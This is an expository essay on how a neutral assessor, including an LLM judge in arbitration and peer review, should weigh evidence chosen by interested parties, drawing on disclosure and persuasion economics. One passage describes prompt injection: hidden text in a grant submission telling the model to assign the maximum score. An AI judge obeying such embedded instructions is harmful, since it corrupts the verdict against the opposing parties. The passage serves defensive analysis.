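# How a neutral AI assessor should weigh evidence chosen by opposing parties

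## An assessor who sees only what the parties submit

Many decisions depend on material supplied by people with something to gain. A judge settles a contract claim using documents that the two companies file, and a funding agency scores an application from someone who wants the money. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how far decision-makers can rely on such material, mostly under the names "disclosure" and "persuasion". Lawyers have studied the question for much longer. Several organisations have now begun using large language models for part of the reading and weighing.

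An assessor, human or AI, has to determine a fact it does not know, such as whether a builder finished the work. The assessor has no stake in the outcome and tries to reach a verdict that matches the fact. One or more parties each want a particular verdict, whatever the fact is. The parties also control the record, so the assessor learns about the case only through what they submit. When the assessor is a large language model, researchers call it an LLM judge.

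### Where AI systems already do this

Arbitration, the private settling of disputes outside court, comes closest to a setting where the assessor sees only what the parties submit. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit body, launched an "AI Arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes argued on documents alone. The launch notice, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), describes a system that learned from the association's past construction awards and that parties must opt into. The association's *AI Arbitrator* page now lists commercial disputes as well.

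Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), each side files its argument, exhibits and legal authority. The software drafts an award, and a human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs it. Both the software and the human may consider only the position, argument and evidence in the parties' submissions. If the respondent files nothing, the case still goes ahead. According to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the system had not produced its first award by March 2026.

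Peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers before publication, has used AI on a larger scale. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) announced that language models would write extra reviews for its 2026 conference, but would not score papers or decide whether to accept them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system took less than a day to review all 22,977 papers that reached full review, for under a dollar each. The system was less confined to what was submitted than an arbitrator is, since it could run code and search the web for related work, but it had no access to experiments that authors ran and left out. It seems to have had a modest influence, as 13.8% of the committee members who answered a survey agreed that the AI review had changed their view of the paper. NeurIPS, another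 large AI conference, set up an experiment for 2026 that randomly assigns reviewers, paper by paper, to work alone or with access to a language model.

In all of these, a human makes the final decision. That helps if the AI misreads a file, but much less if the file itself is lopsided, because the human reads the same file.

### Evidence, talk and odds

Some of what a party submits is verifiable evidence, also called hard evidence, which the party can withhold but cannot fake. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) formally defines arguments as verifiable when the true state of the world restricts which arguments a party can make. For example, a builder who never received the steel has no genuine delivery note to file.

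Cheap talk is the opposite, a costless statement that nobody can check, such as "our workmanship was excellent". Suppose some form of words did raise a party's chance of winning. A party who wants the same verdict whatever the truth would then use those words in every case, true or false, and an assessor who knows this should give them no weight. (Cheap talk can carry some information when the speaker's interests partly coincide with the listener's, but the parties here just want to win.)

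The likelihood ratio measures how much an observation should change the assessor's confidence in a claim. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio of 14 turns even odds into 14 to 1, a probability of about 93%. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

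The last term is equilibrium, in which each participant does as well as it can given what the others do, and the assessor's beliefs match how the parties actually behave. The second condition is strong because it assumes an ideal reasoner who has correctly worked out each party's strategy. Only measurement can show whether any actual assessor, particularly an LLM judge, comes close to this ideal.

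### What a submission is evidence of

The central principle is that the assessor must condition on the event "this party chose to submit this", not on the event "this is true". Conditioning on an event means revising one's probabilities on learning that it happened. The same documents can support very different conclusions depending on which of the two events the assessor conditions on.

Suppose a product has gone through ten tests. A good product passes eight and a bad one passes four, and the assessor initially thinks the two are equally likely. The assessor receives three results, all passes, and the laboratory confirms that each is genuine.

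Suppose first that somebody drew the three results at random. There are 120 ways to choose three tests out of ten. All three are passes in 56 of those choices if the product is good and in 4 if it is bad, so the chance of seeing three passes is about 47% for a good product and about 3% for a bad one. The likelihood ratio is 56/4 = 14, and the assessor should now be about 93% confident that the product is good.

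If the seller instead chooses which results to submit, on a form with room for three, a seller with a good product picks three of its eight passes, and a seller with a bad product picks three of its four. The assessor is certain to see three passes in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the assessor should stay at 50%, even though the three certificates are the same genuine ones as before.

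Suppose the seller submits certificates for tests 2, 5 and 9. They establish that the product passed those tests, and if every test is equally likely to be among the passes, a good product is 14 times as likely as a bad one to have passed all three. But if the seller has no favourite among the all-pass sets, the way the certificates were chosen exactly cancels this evidence. The seller of a good product has 56 such sets to choose from and would submit this one 1 time in 56, while the seller of a bad product has 4 and would submit it 1 time in 4. The probability that the assessor receives these three certificates is therefore 56/120 × 1/56 = 1/120 for a good product and 4/120 × 1/4 = 1/120 for a bad one.

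An assessor often does not know whether a party selected the evidence. The table shows what happens if there is some chance that the seller chose the three results, and otherwise they are a random sample. This chance is the same for good and bad products.

| Chance that the seller picked | Three passes if good | Three passes if bad | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that the product is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
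| 0% | 47% | 3% | 14 | 93% |
| 10% | 52% | 13% | 4 | 80% |
| 50% | 73% | 52% | 1.4 | 59% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |

If the assessor thinks there is even a one-in-ten chance that the party picked the results, most of the ratio disappears, because a bad product would very rarely show three passes in a random draw. When a bad product does show three passes, picking is usually the reason, even if it happens only occasionally.

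Hand-picked evidence can still be decisive. If the form has room for five results and a bad product has only four passes to show, five passes prove the product is good. When a seller shows only four, the assessor has reason to ask where the fifth is, which is the first step in the reasoning that game theorists call unraveling.

Heckett and Conitzer give a similar example with two parties. A politician wants to know whether past rises in the minimum wage coincided with higher or lower productivity, and asks two economists on opposite sides for four historical cases each. Of 40 rises, 32 support one side and 8 the other, but the politician does not know which side has the 32. Both economists can easily find four cases. So, as Heckett and Conitzer point out, the politician learns nothing from the four cases on each side, although all of them are real and checked.

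*Updating Probabilities* (2014) introduces the underlying mistake with the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a car. In the standard version, the host knows where the car is and must open a door that the contestant did not pick and that hides a goat. He opens door 3. If the car is behind door 2, he had to open door 3. If the car is behind door 1, he could have opened door 2 or door 3, and would have opened door 3 only half the time. The car is therefore twice as likely to be behind door 2 as door 1, and the contestant should switch. Conditioning only on "the car is not behind door 3" gives each of the two doors a probability of one half, because it ignores how the host chose which door to open.

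The mistake is to reason in what *Updating Probabilities* calls a "naive space", which contains only the possible places for the car. The paper's "sophisticated space" also contains the host's protocol, meaning what he would have said in every circumstance, and ordinary conditioning in that space gives the right answer. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) also attributes the error to the choice of space, not to conditioning itself. The naive shortcut is safe under a known criterion, coarsening at random, which roughly requires the observation to be equally probable in every state of the world compatible with it. A random draw of test results meets the criterion. The seller's choice fails it, because the probability of the observation is 1 in 56 in one state and 1 in 4 in another.

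The principle is hard to apply because the assessor must know what each party would have submitted if the facts had been different, and *Updating Probabilities* concedes that the relevant probabilities are often unclear. Sometimes the need for the larger space becomes apparent only after the fact. The test example makes the task easier because the assessor knows that there were exactly ten tests. An arbitrator who receives six photographs of a building site does not usually know whether the contractor took only those six or hundreds more.

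### Four things a party can do

The figure of 14 relied on several assumptions, and a party has a way to break each of them.

When a party withholds or selects evidence, the assessor can no longer assume that it sees a fair sample of what exists. In the example of the seller with the three-result form, every document is authentic, but together they give the wrong impression.

When a party designs the tests, they may separate good products from bad ones less well than the assessor thinks. Suppose the seller commissions ten easier tests, and a good product passes all ten while a bad one passes nine. Even if an outsider draws three results at random, a bad product shows three passes 70% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.4. The seller has hidden nothing and said nothing false. An assessor who knows how easy the tests were will calculate this ratio correctly, but one who assumes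 the usual tests will still get 14. Researchers can do the same when they choose the benchmark for their own method.

Fabrication breaks the assumption that the facts limit what a party can submit. If forging a certificate takes no effort or money and nobody can detect it, the seller of a bad product can print a fifth pass, and five passes no longer prove anything. The certificates are then cheap talk rather than verifiable evidence. Most real documents fall between the two, because faking them takes some effort or money and is sometimes detected. In the minimum-wage example, the cases count as verifiable because the politician checks all eight, and an economist who submits one that fails the check loses at once.

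The fourth option is to place instructions to the assessor inside the submission, which is called prompt injection when the assessor is an AI. This breaks a basic, unstated assumption in models of disclosure, that a document affects the verdict only as evidence. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a design for public funding agencies and lists places where an applicant might hide such text, such as white lettering, file metadata and comment fields. Real cases have turned up in peer review and in court. A hidden line telling the model to assign the maximum score is not evidence about the quality of the research. An ideal reasoner would treat it as evidence about the applicant, probably damaging, but an LLM judge may simply follow the instruction.

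Bicakci distinguishes this from what he calls applicant gaming, in which the applicant learns a model's biases or the keywords that it scores highly and writes the proposal to suit them. Gaming works through the proposal's visible content, so it belongs with design, and removing hidden text does not prevent it.

### What "neutral" promises

The arbitration rules show what people ordinarily mean by a neutral decision-maker. They require the human arbitrator to disclose any bias, any financial or personal interest in the outcome, and any past or present relationship with a party or its representatives. These duties are useful because the arbitrator might want one side to win, but an assessor who meets all of them can still be wrong in a predictable direction.

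Suppose a hundred sellers, half of them with bad products, each submit three hand-picked passing results. A neutral assessor who treats those results as a random draw will be 93% confident that each product is good, even though 50 are bad. The assessor has treated all the sellers alike, but every mistake benefits a seller, and having no stake in the outcome does not correct this. The assessor would need to know, or at least ask, how the sellers chose their results.

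Consistency can even make the problem worse. Some people who commented on the AAAI reviews praised them as more objective and consistent than human ones, while others worried that authors would start writing for the AI's preferences and that scientific quality would suffer. Both can be true, because a consistent reader is easier to write for. For this reason, Bicakci's design withholds the model and its scoring guide from applicants.

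Skilled reading also cannot make up for evidence that the parties leave out. To test their system, Biswas and colleagues had a language model insert errors into published papers and counted how many the reviews caught. The full system found 64%, against 43% for a single plain prompt. That is a real improvement at finding errors in a paper's text, but an experiment that researchers ran and left out would not appear there.

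## What to infer when one party withholds evidence

An assessor who asks a seller where the fifth certificate is has taken the first step in an argument that the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. They concluded that, under the right conditions, a party gains nothing by withholding unfavourable evidence, and the assessor learns everything relevant that the party knows, even without the power to demand documents.

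In the simplest version, one seller holds a laboratory report that gives the product's quality as a number between 0 and 1. The seller can submit the report or withhold it, but cannot alter it. The assessor then estimates the quality as the average across all products consistent with what it has seen. The seller wants the highest possible estimate, and no rival can supply the evidence if the seller withholds it.

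### How silence unravels

Suppose the report can show only five grades, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, all equally likely. If no seller submitted a report, the assessor's estimate would be the average, 0.5. Sellers with grades of 0.75 and 1 submit because they can beat that. Silence then comes only from the three lower grades, which average 0.25, so the seller with 0.5 submits too. That leaves 0 and 0.25, with an average of 0.125, so the seller with 0.25 submits. Only a seller with a grade of 0 has no reason to submit, and the assessor correctly reads silence as 0.

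Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the result without going through rounds. His salesman can make any true statement about his data, however vague. Write x for the data and r(x) for the statement that the salesman makes when he has those data. He could always reveal x in full, and he would do so if that brought a higher estimate than r(x) does. So in equilibrium, for every x,

estimate given x ≤ estimate given r(x).

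Averaged over all the data that the salesman might have had, both sides equal the average quality of all products. This is because the buyer's beliefs match how the salesman behaves, so the buyer can overestimate some products only by underestimating others. Since the left side is never above the right side and their averages are equal, the two must be equal for every x (apart from cases with zero probability). The buyer's estimate is therefore always the one it would have formed after seeing everything. Milgrom notes that the argument is essentially Grossman's.

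The buyer in this equilibrium assumes the worst that a statement allows, which Milgrom calls extreme scepticism. If the salesman says that a product "meets or exceeds" some standard, the buyer concludes that it does not exceed the standard by much.

The result depends on several assumptions. The assessor must know that the party holds the evidence. Milgrom acknowledges that this assumes a lot, since his buyer can in effect check a statement like "I have reported everything I know." Submitting the evidence must also take no money or effort, and the party must be unable to fake it.

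The assessor also has to be sceptical and act on what it reads. Milgrom's game has another equilibrium in which the buyer resolves to ignore the salesman, who then has no reason to tell him anything useful. Milgrom rules this out by requiring the buyer to act in his own interest after every possible report. The argument also assumes that the assessor knows which way the party wants the verdict to go, and that it responds to every small improvement in the evidence.

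If submitting evidence is costly, silence no longer implies the worst. Suppose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and submission costs the seller 0.1, in the same units as the estimate. Sellers with quality below 0.2 then stay silent. The assessor estimates a silent seller's quality as the average for that group, 0.1, so a seller at exactly 0.2 ends up with 0.1 whether or not it submits. However, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, warn that full disclosure can survive such costs, especially when extremely bad outcomes are common or when the cost varies. They also show that the same framework covers a party with no evidence, by treating its disclosure cost as infinite.

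### When the party may have nothing to show

Honest parties often have no document to give. A contractor may never have photographed the east wall, or a laboratory may have lost the sample. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) studies a version of this problem in company finance, where managers are reluctant to release information such as earnings forecasts even though the release would not change the firm's future earnings. In its model, some managers have no information and cannot prove that they have none, so a manager with bad news can pretend to be one of them. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) examines the same uncertainty and finds that managers disclose only part of what they know.

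In the seller's case, suppose again that quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With probability p, regardless of the quality, the seller has a report that shows it exactly. Otherwise, there is no report. A seller who has a report submits it if it shows a higher quality than the assessor would estimate without one, and hides it if it shows a lower quality. That estimate is therefore the cutoff, t.

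Silence can then arise in two ways. The seller may have nothing, which happens with probability 1 − p, and such products have an average quality of 1/2. Or the seller may be hiding a report below t, which happens with probability p·t, and those products average t/2. The average quality behind silence is

[(1 − p)·(1/2) + p·t·(t/2)] / [(1 − p) + p·t].

A seller whose report shows exactly t must be indifferent between submitting it and staying silent, so this average has to equal t. Setting the two equal and multiplying out gives

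p·t² + 2(1 − p)·t − (1 − p) = 0,

which has one positive solution, t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

If p is 3/4, then t is 1/3 and half of all sellers stay silent. Half of the silent sellers have no report to show, and their products average 1/2. The other half are hiding reports, and their products average 1/6. The average across all silent sellers is therefore 1/3, the value the assessor assigns to a product when its seller is silent.

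| Chance that the seller has a report (p) | Cutoff, and estimate after silence (t) | Sellers who stay silent | Silent sellers who are hiding a report | Average loss to a seller with nothing to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% | 0.09 |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% | 0.17 |
| 96% | 0.17 | 20% | 80% | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% | 0.41 |

The assessor is right about silent sellers on average, but it overrates every seller who is hiding a report, since their products are all worse than t, and underrates sellers with nothing to show, whose products average 0.5. The underrating grows as evidence becomes more common, so a contractor who lost the site records in a fire suffers most in a trade where everyone keeps records. More careful reasoning does not help the assessor tell the two groups apart, because it sees the same silence from both. It would need another fact, such as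 proof of the fire.

The assessor should be suspicious of silence only up to a point. If it doesn't know the cutoff, it will estimate the average quality behind silence at 0.5 whether it guesses 0, meaning that no seller hides anything, or 1, meaning that every seller hides everything. Between these guesses, the estimate falls and then rises. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) also describes this U shape. The estimate is lowest at the equilibrium cutoff, which Bertomeu and colleagues call the minimum principle. For p = 3/4, no pattern of hiding could push the average quality behind silence below 1/3, so the evidence can't support an estimate of 0.1.

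Jung and Kwon also describe how withholding can come to light. If investors learn bad news from another source, and managers then release information showing that things are not as bad as feared, the managers had been holding it back. In the example with p = 3/4, a seller whose report shows 0.25 stays silent at first. If the assessor then learns from another source that the quality is at most 0.5, its estimate after silence drops to 1/6. That is below 0.25, so the seller produces the report.

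### Misjudging how often evidence exists

This assumes that the assessor knows p. In practice, the assessor has to estimate how often a party in this position would hold a document of this kind. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) points out that, at any given cutoff, a higher p makes silence more likely to be concealment. Errors in p therefore directly affect the verdict. They also change how the parties behave, if the parties can predict how the assessor will interpret silence.

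Suppose p is really 3/4 but the assessor thinks it is 1/2. It then assigns silent sellers a value of 0.41, so sellers whose reports show between 0.33 and 0.41 also hide them. The true average among silent sellers is only 0.34, so they benefit on average from the assessor's error.

Now suppose p is 1/2 but the assessor thinks it is 3/4. It values silent sellers at 0.33, so more sellers submit their reports. But the true average among the silent sellers is 0.42. Three-quarters of them have no report to submit, and they bear most of the loss from the assessor's mistake.

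An assessor with no estimate of p might fall back on a crude rule. It could ignore silence and always answer 0.5, or it could apply the unraveling argument in full and read every silence as 0. Under the second rule, every seller with a report submits it. The silent sellers are therefore the ones with no report to withhold, yet the assessor gives each of them the lowest possible mark.

With p = 3/4, reading silence as 0 gives an average squared error of 0.083 across all sellers. Ignoring silence gives 0.052, and reading it correctly gives 0.037. In this example, reading silence as 0 is more accurate than ignoring it only if p is above 6/7, or about 86%. "They would have shown it if it were good" is therefore a sensible rule for documents that almost everyone in the party's position has, such as a company's own invoices, but a bad one for documents that exist only by luck.

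The assessor is often unsure how much evidence exists, as with the contractor's six photographs. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, studies a hedge fund that trades privately for an unknown period before it takes outside money. The manager can drop the earliest returns from the record but cannot pick out individual good weeks. However long the record is, investors cannot rule out that the manager dropped earlier returns, so they always remain somewhat suspicious.

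Managers in Jiang's equilibrium sometimes include a poor early stretch that they could have cut. If they always cut such stretches, an empty record would look so bad that a manager with a slightly poor history would do better to show all of it. But investors give the manager no extra credit for the bad weeks. An assessor should not assume that a file is complete just because it contains some unfavourable items.

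### Verdicts with only a few possible outcomes

Unraveling starts when the party with the best evidence discloses it to distinguish itself from parties with weaker evidence, because better evidence brings a better verdict. If an arbitrator only allows or rejects a claim, a party whose case is already strong enough to win gains nothing by disclosing better evidence.

*Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) gives an example with a seller and a buyer. Quality is again equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer buys the product with an add-on (the bundle) if the product's expected quality is at least 3/4, the product alone if it is between 1/2 and 3/4, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the seller makes money only on the bundle. If the seller always proved the exact quality, the bundle would sell a quarter of the time.

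The seller can do better by proving only that the quality is at least 1/2, whenever that is true. Products above 1/2 have an average quality of 3/4, which is just enough for the buyer to accept, so the buyer takes the bundle half the time. A seller whose product has a quality of 0.95 could prove it, but would still sell only one bundle.

A group can also combine fairly poor products with good ones. If the product alone earns half as much as the bundle, the seller's best equilibrium groups products between 0.25 and about 0.31 with those above 0.69. The buyer takes the bundle for every product in this group, so the fairly poor ones earn the seller more than middling products, which sell without the add-on.

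Full disclosure is still an equilibrium in this game, and the best one for the buyer. If the buyer reads "at least 1/2" as exactly 1/2, a seller at 0.95 has to prove more to sell the bundle. But the generous reading also matches how sellers behave when they expect it, so the buyer no longer has to be sceptical in equilibrium. An assessor that reports a probability or a detailed score restores parties' reason to prove more, but only if the people who use the score do more than check whether it clears a threshold.

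### What the evidence shows and what showing it reveals

So far, the party's report has contained everything the party knows. Real parties usually know more than their documents show, and their choice to submit a document may reveal some of it. Bull and Watson (2018), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, distinguish the face-value signal, which the assessor gets from the fact that the document exists, from the litigant-type signal, which is the information about the party's private knowledge that the assessor gets from the decision to disclose.

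Their example is a robbery at 10 p.m. The defendant has a time-stamped video of him at a stadium 20 miles away at 9:20. The video does not clear him, since he could have driven to the robbery in time, but an innocent person may be more likely to have such a video than a guilty one.

Suppose such a video exists for 60% of innocent defendants and 40% of guilty ones, and that defendants know whether they are guilty. At face value, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 in favour of innocence. If the jury thinks guilty defendants would always show the video, perhaps because they planned it as an alibi, while innocent ones would show it only half the time, the ratio becomes (0.6 × 0.5)/(0.4 × 1) = 0.75, and the video counts against the defendant. If the jury instead thinks innocent defendants would always show it and guilty ones only half the time, the ratio is 3. Similarly, the seller's three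 hand-picked certificates had a likelihood ratio of 14 at face value, but the seller's choice to submit them reduced it to 1.

Bull and Watson worry that the jury and the defendant may hold different beliefs about these choices. An innocent defendant may withhold the video because he expects the jury to be suspicious, while a guilty one may show it because he expects a favorable reading. If the jury thinks that only an innocent person would show the video, it moves them in the wrong direction, even though everyone is reasoning correctly from what they believe. This could not happen in equilibrium, but Bull and Watson see good reason to doubt that litigants and juries coordinate so well.

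The problem disappears when the face value is strong enough. The model also includes some chance that a lawyer or judge will insist on showing the evidence, whatever the defendant wants. With the numbers above, if this chance is greater than two-thirds, the video helps the defendant no matter what the jury thinks about motives. Innocent and guilty defendants then both show it, so the jury can take it at face value.

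Where the face value is too weak for this, Bull and Watson argue that a court may do better to exclude the evidence. They relate this to Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if a danger such as misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. Their argument depends on judging each rule by the worst result that rational behaviour allows, which is a cautious standard. An assessor that cares about average accuracy, and has good grounds for its beliefs about who discloses what, would often lose useful information by excluding such evidence.

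### Whether people are sceptical enough

Economists have tested people's scepticism in the laboratory for decades. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple game in which a sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver. They also asked senders what they expected receivers to do, and asked receivers what they believed about undisclosed information.

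Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unraveling was incomplete. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers' actions were closely related to their stated beliefs, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

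This suggests that the senders were responding sensibly to receivers who were too generous. In the model where every seller has a report, an assessor who rates silent sellers' products at 0.3 gives every seller below 0.3 a reason to hide the report, and those sellers' products actually average 0.15. How far unraveling goes therefore depends on how sceptical the assessor is of silence. The role of feedback is worrying for real assessors because an arbitrator or grant reviewer seldom finds out later what evidence a silent party had.

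Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, compared hiding evidence with selecting it. They used six versions of a game in which each sender saw signals about the truth and could disclose up to one or up to three of them, depending on the version. Senders saw 10 signals, 50 signals, or only as many as they were allowed to disclose. In the last case, they could hide signals but had no surplus to choose from.

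Receivers guessed too high in all six. They became more sceptical when senders had more signals to choose from, but not sceptical enough. Their mistakes were about equally large for hidden and selected evidence. Selection did more damage overall because it was far more common. Senders with plenty of signals could nearly always fill the available slots with good ones.

For the same reason, Farina and colleagues conclude that requiring senders to fill every slot does little when evidence is plentiful. Some senders also held back flattering signals when the truth was bad, apparently because they disliked misleading people. This made the senders as a group more informative than the theory predicts. The receivers in this experiment always knew how many signals the sender had, but Farina and colleagues acknowledge that receivers outside the laboratory often do not.

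## What changes when two opposed parties submit evidence

An opponent can make up for some of an assessor's lack of scepticism, because it can submit what the first party left out.

Milgrom and Roberts (1985; journal version 1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a sophisticated assessor who knows what the parties want may not need competition, and that competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated one. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can be enough even for an unsophisticated assessor.

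### Why a naive assessor can reach the right verdict

Suppose a builder claims $100,000 from an owner, and both hold a site survey showing that the right sum is $40,000. The builder wants the highest award possible and the owner wants the lowest. The arbitrator takes every document at face value and never considers what is missing.

If the arbitrator is about to award $60,000, the owner stands to lose $20,000 and submits the survey. If the arbitrator is about to award $25,000, the builder submits it. Neither side gains by submitting it only when the arbitrator is about to award $40,000, which is already the right amount. With a lone seller, the assessor had to discourage withholding by assuming the worst about anything undisclosed. Here each party can submit what the other withholds, so the assessor only has to read the evidence it receives.

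*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) includes a modern version of the argument for an assessor with only two possible verdicts, the setting in which a lone party could safely keep its evidence vague. Suppose again that a product's quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that a buyer should buy if it is at least 1/2. If every seller stays silent, the average quality is 1/2, so the buyer always buys and is wrong half the time. Now add a competitor that holds the same report and wants to stop the sale. It submits the report whenever quality is below 1/2, so the buyer makes no mistakes. Sanesi and Vaccari prove that the verdict is right in every equilibrium of their disclosure game, except possibly when the case is exactly on the borderline.

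The conditions are demanding:

- For every wrong verdict, at least one party must prefer the right one. If the arbitrator could also blame an absent subcontractor, the builder and the owner might both be happy with that.
- The party that a mistake would hurt must hold evidence that corrects it, and the evidence must be strong enough to convince this particular assessor.
- Submitting the evidence must cost that party less than the mistake would. Demougin and Fluet (2007), in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, restate the result for courts with just these two provisos, that both litigants have access to all the verifiable evidence and that submission costs are small compared to the stakes.
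- Neither party can forge evidence. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) describes misreporting in this case as "prohibitively expensive".
- The assessor, however naive about silence, must accept proof when it sees it.

### How little the parties need to prove

An assessor is unlikely to get a survey that establishes the exact sum. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, studied parties who speak in turn and can prove only some of what they know. They found that the assessor can reach the right conclusion even when the parties can prove surprisingly little, as long as it knows that their preferences conflict. It needs to know almost nothing else about their preferences or strategies, because somebody has an incentive to correct any mistaken inference it draws.

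Suppose, for example, that there are eleven possible awards, from nothing to $100,000 in steps of $10,000. Nobody can prove which one is right, but each side can disprove any wrong one. The arbitrator picks a sum and invites objections. If the sum is too high, the owner disproves it, and if it is too low, the builder does. The arbitrator then picks another sum that nobody has ruled out. After at most ten corrections, only the right sum is left. The arbitrator needs to know only that one side wants more and the other wants less.

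This would fail at the first step if the parties could prove nothing, because the owner would object to $60,000 whether or not it was too high. Sanesi and Vaccari also analyze a cheap-talk version, in which each party recommends the verdict it prefers. The assessor learns the answer when the two recommendations agree, but they never agree if the parties want opposite verdicts regardless of the truth.

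### What to infer when both parties are silent

So far, the party that a mistake would hurt has always had something to submit. Suppose instead that a single document settles a dispute between A and B and is equally likely to favour either. A finds the document with probability 0.9 and B finds it with probability 0.5. A party that finds the document submits it only if it favours that party, and the assessor cannot check whether a silent party found it.

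Imagine 200 such disputes. The document favours A in 100 of them, and A finds and submits it in 90. It favours B in the other 100, and B submits it in 50. That leaves 60 disputes in which both are silent, of which 10 favour A and 50 favour B. After silence, the chance that the document favours A is therefore

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 1/6.

If A were the only party able to search, A's silence would also include the 50 disputes in which B would have produced the document, and A's chance would be 10/110, or 1/11. A reader who ignores the reasons for silence would say 1/2. Because B has also failed to produce the document, A's silence counts somewhat less against A, but the odds are still five to one against A.

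The table shows the number of wrong verdicts reached by two assessors. The sceptical assessor decides for whichever side the parties' silence favours, and the naive assessor tosses a coin.

| Who can search | Silent disputes out of 200 | Chance that the document favours A after silence | Wrong verdicts, sceptical assessor | Wrong verdicts, naive assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 110 | 1/11 | 10 | 55 |
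| Only B | 150 | 2/3 | 50 | 75 |
| Both | 60 | 1/6 | 10 | 30 |

When B submits evidence as well as A, the naive assessor's mistakes fall from 55 to 30, while the sceptical assessor's stay at 10. B's documents only confirm verdicts the sceptical assessor would have reached without them, although it can now be certain of 50 of those verdicts. This fits Milgrom and Roberts's finding that a sophisticated assessor may not need competition between the parties.

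### Who should bear the burden of proof

The burden of proof determines which party loses when the evidence is balanced or does not address the question. In the example, the assessor should place it on A, because A would probably have found a helpful document if one existed.

Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, analyses an arbitrator who sets the compensation that a defendant owes a plaintiff. The arbitrator can verify what they submit but not how much they know, so unraveling fails. In a class of equilibria, however, the arbitrator can follow a simple rule that uses nothing but a probability distribution over the facts. The distribution contains an allowance for how well informed each party is, so the arbitrator can change its rule when their information changes. In the two-party example, the same kind of allowance turns 1/2 into 1/6. (In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial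 Procedures in Arbitration* (1998), Shin traces the advantage of hearing both parties, over an arbitrator's own investigation, to the effective use of this burden.)

The same reasoning works for sums of money. Suppose the right award is equally likely to be any share of A's claim, and the document shows exactly which. A submits it if it shows more than the arbitrator would award after silence, and B submits it if it shows less. If A finds the document with probability a and B with probability b, the calculation for the lone seller carries over, and the award after silence is

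t = √(1 − a) / (√(1 − a) + √(1 − b)).

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, A gets 31% of the claim. A would get 24% if B could not search, and half if both were equally good at searching.

This burden can be overcome. If the assessor has other grounds for putting the probability that the document favours A above 5/6, it should still decide for A after silence, because those odds of more than five to one in A's favour outweigh the five to one against A from the silence. A party with good access to evidence can also win on an incomplete file if the file is strong enough.

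Demougin and Fluet show that the inference to draw from silence depends on how likely each party is to have more evidence. In their model of a negligence suit, a patient and a physician both hold some basic evidence, and each may or may not have the rest. In one numerical case, the basic evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 in favour of negligence. If the patient has the rest with probability 0.8 and the physician with probability 0.6, and neither produces more, the ratio falls to just under 1 and the patient loses. If the two probabilities are swapped, the ratio rises to about 3, and the physician loses unless he produces something better. If the probabilities are equal, the two parties' motives for hiding evidence cancel out, and the basic evidence can be taken at face value. Demougin and Fluet want rules that make physicians take care, which is a different aim from avoiding wrong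 verdicts, but the arithmetic for interpreting silence is the same.

They also find that when evidence is costly, what silence means can depend on what everyone expects. Suppose the physician has to pay for an expert report. If the court will clear him without it, he has no reason to commission one, so his silence means little and the court is justified in clearing him. If the court will find against him without it, he commissions one whenever it would help. His silence then suggests that a report would not have helped, which justifies finding against him. Both outcomes can be equilibria in the same case, and a fixed burden of proof can then settle which one the parties and the court expect.

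### When a rival makes a party disclose less

*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, by the economists Navin Kartik, Frances Xu Lee and Wing Suen, finds that a party facing an opponent may disclose less than it would alone, depending on whether the parties pay for disclosing or for concealing. In the paper's main model, each party may have a separate piece of evidence, rather than both looking for the same document, and each wants to push the assessor's final probability as far as possible in one direction.

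If parties can disclose or conceal evidence without expense or penalty, each submits the same evidence whether or not a rival is also submitting, because either way it wants its own part of the record to look as good as possible. The assessor therefore gains a second source and still receives everything the first would have submitted alone.

Suppose A's evidence implies a probability of 0.4 that A is right, while the assessor would infer 0.3 from A's silence. Submitting the evidence reduces A's payoff by 0.1 in the same units. Without B, A is indifferent between submitting and staying silent, since 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Now suppose B also submits evidence, which settles the question half the time. If A stays silent, the assessor remains at 0.3 in half the cases. In the other half, B's evidence reveals the truth, and A expects an average of 0.4 because it believes its own evidence. Silence is now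 worth 0.35 to A, while submission is still worth only 0.3, so A withholds its evidence.

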